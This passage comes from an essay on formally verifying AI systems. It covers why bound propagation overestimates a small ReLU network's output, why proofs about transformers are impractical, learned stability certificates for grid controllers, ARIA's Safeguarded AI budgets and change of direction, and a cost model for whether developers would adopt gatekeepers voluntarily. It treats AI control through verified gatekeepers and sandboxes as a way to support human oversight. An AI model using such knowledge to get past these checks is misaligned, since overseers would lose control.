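h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), output = h₁ + h₂.

The output is the distance between the two inputs, so it never exceeds 1. A simple verification method works out the range of each value in turn. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and the method gives an upper limit of 2 for the output. This limit is too high because the method doesn't account for the fact that h₁ and h₂ can't both be positive. Treating x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂ as separate cases gives the correct limit of 1, but in a larger network each such split can double the number of cases, so a hundred splits could produce about 10³⁰ cases.

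Better methods avoid many of these cases, but Omohundro agrees that they are unlikely to be practical for transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. Hatfield-Dodds says that even a few billion parameters, which is small for a language model, are far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. He adds that a proof that treats a network's numbers as exact would establish nothing about the real network, because computers round them. Ammann largely agrees, and says that her approach doesn't seek guarantees about large models. *Provably safe systems* proposes avoiding the problem by extracting what a network has learned and rewriting it as ordinary code that AI can verify.

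AI that writes proofs may not make trained networks much easier to verify. The seL4 team spent most of its effort finding invariants, but people had designed the kernel and had some idea why it worked. Nobody designs the internal workings of a trained network, and the network may not have a short invariant to find. The property to be proved is also hard to state formally. "Never gives harmful advice" has no agreed formal meaning, and whether advice does harm depends on what the user does with it.

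Researchers have better prospects with small networks that control machines. There, engineers can state useful properties, such as that a system stays stable or never leaves a safe region. Ammann wrote in May 2026 that even so, a direct proof that a network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach. She favours learned certificates. A certificate for stability is a function V that is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step:

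V(next state) < V(current state).

For example, if a controller halves the error x at each step, V = x² works because V falls to a quarter of its previous value. For a complicated system, AI can search for V and a small trusted program can check it. Automation helps here, but the certificate still depends on a model of the grid. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists work on certificates like these, on certifying AI agents and on verifying neural networks, but most of this work is still theoretical.

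### What Safeguarded AI has shown about cost

ARIA, a British government research agency, is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, the largest attempt described here to put these ideas into practice. The programme began in 2024 and aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

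The programme has since moved towards ordinary software. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, who then directed it, says he cancelled a plan to develop specialised AI for the programme because general models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Neither says that gatekeepers proved unworkable, but the programme will now produce less evidence about them.

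ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offers £20 million for verified components, possibly including the software that runs AI models. Teams of two to four people will work in eight-week cycles, and independent attackers will try to break each result. ARIA expects to pay each team £2.5 million to £3.5 million over 10 to 15 months, with up to £200,000 per cycle for computing. If the larger grants go to the longer projects, each cycle will cost roughly £440,000 to £500,000, and more than half of that will be for things other than computing. As with xv6, expert time would still be the largest expense.

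These are budgets, and in early December 2026 the programme's main page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, gave no figures for what any proof had cost. It still said the teams would be announced in the coming months. Ammann says the programme hopes to make verification cheaper and, like Donaldson, expects that people will then have to audit specifications carefully.

### Would developers adopt it voluntarily?

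Evidence from ordinary software supports the prediction that AI companies will verify some of the software around their models. A company bears much of the loss itself if its model, a valuable product, is stolen. Its access controls and sandboxes are also fairly small, and every model it runs can share them. Firms already pay for verification in similar cases, although a proof wouldn't stop an employee from giving away a password.

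The same evidence says little about gatekeepers, because they bring a cost that ordinary verified software rarely has. A cautious gatekeeper blocks some harmless actions, and the developer loses the profit from them. If B is that lost profit, a developer acting in its own interest will adopt a gatekeeper only when

s·L + R > C + B.

Suppose a DNA synthesis company makes $5 million a year in profit from custom orders, and a safety rule unnecessarily blocks a tenth of them. The company loses $500,000 of that profit each year even if every proof is free, and its customers may move to a competitor with no such rule. Most of the harm from an engineered virus would fall on other people, so s is tiny too.

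Voluntary adoption is more plausible where B is small and the operator bears much of the loss, which may be true of a controller that balances an electrical grid. Even then, someone must build and maintain the world model, and no project described here has reported what that costs. A gatekeeper in commercial use, with published figures for the cost of its world model and for the harmless actions it blocked, would be much better evidence than another fall in the price of proofs.
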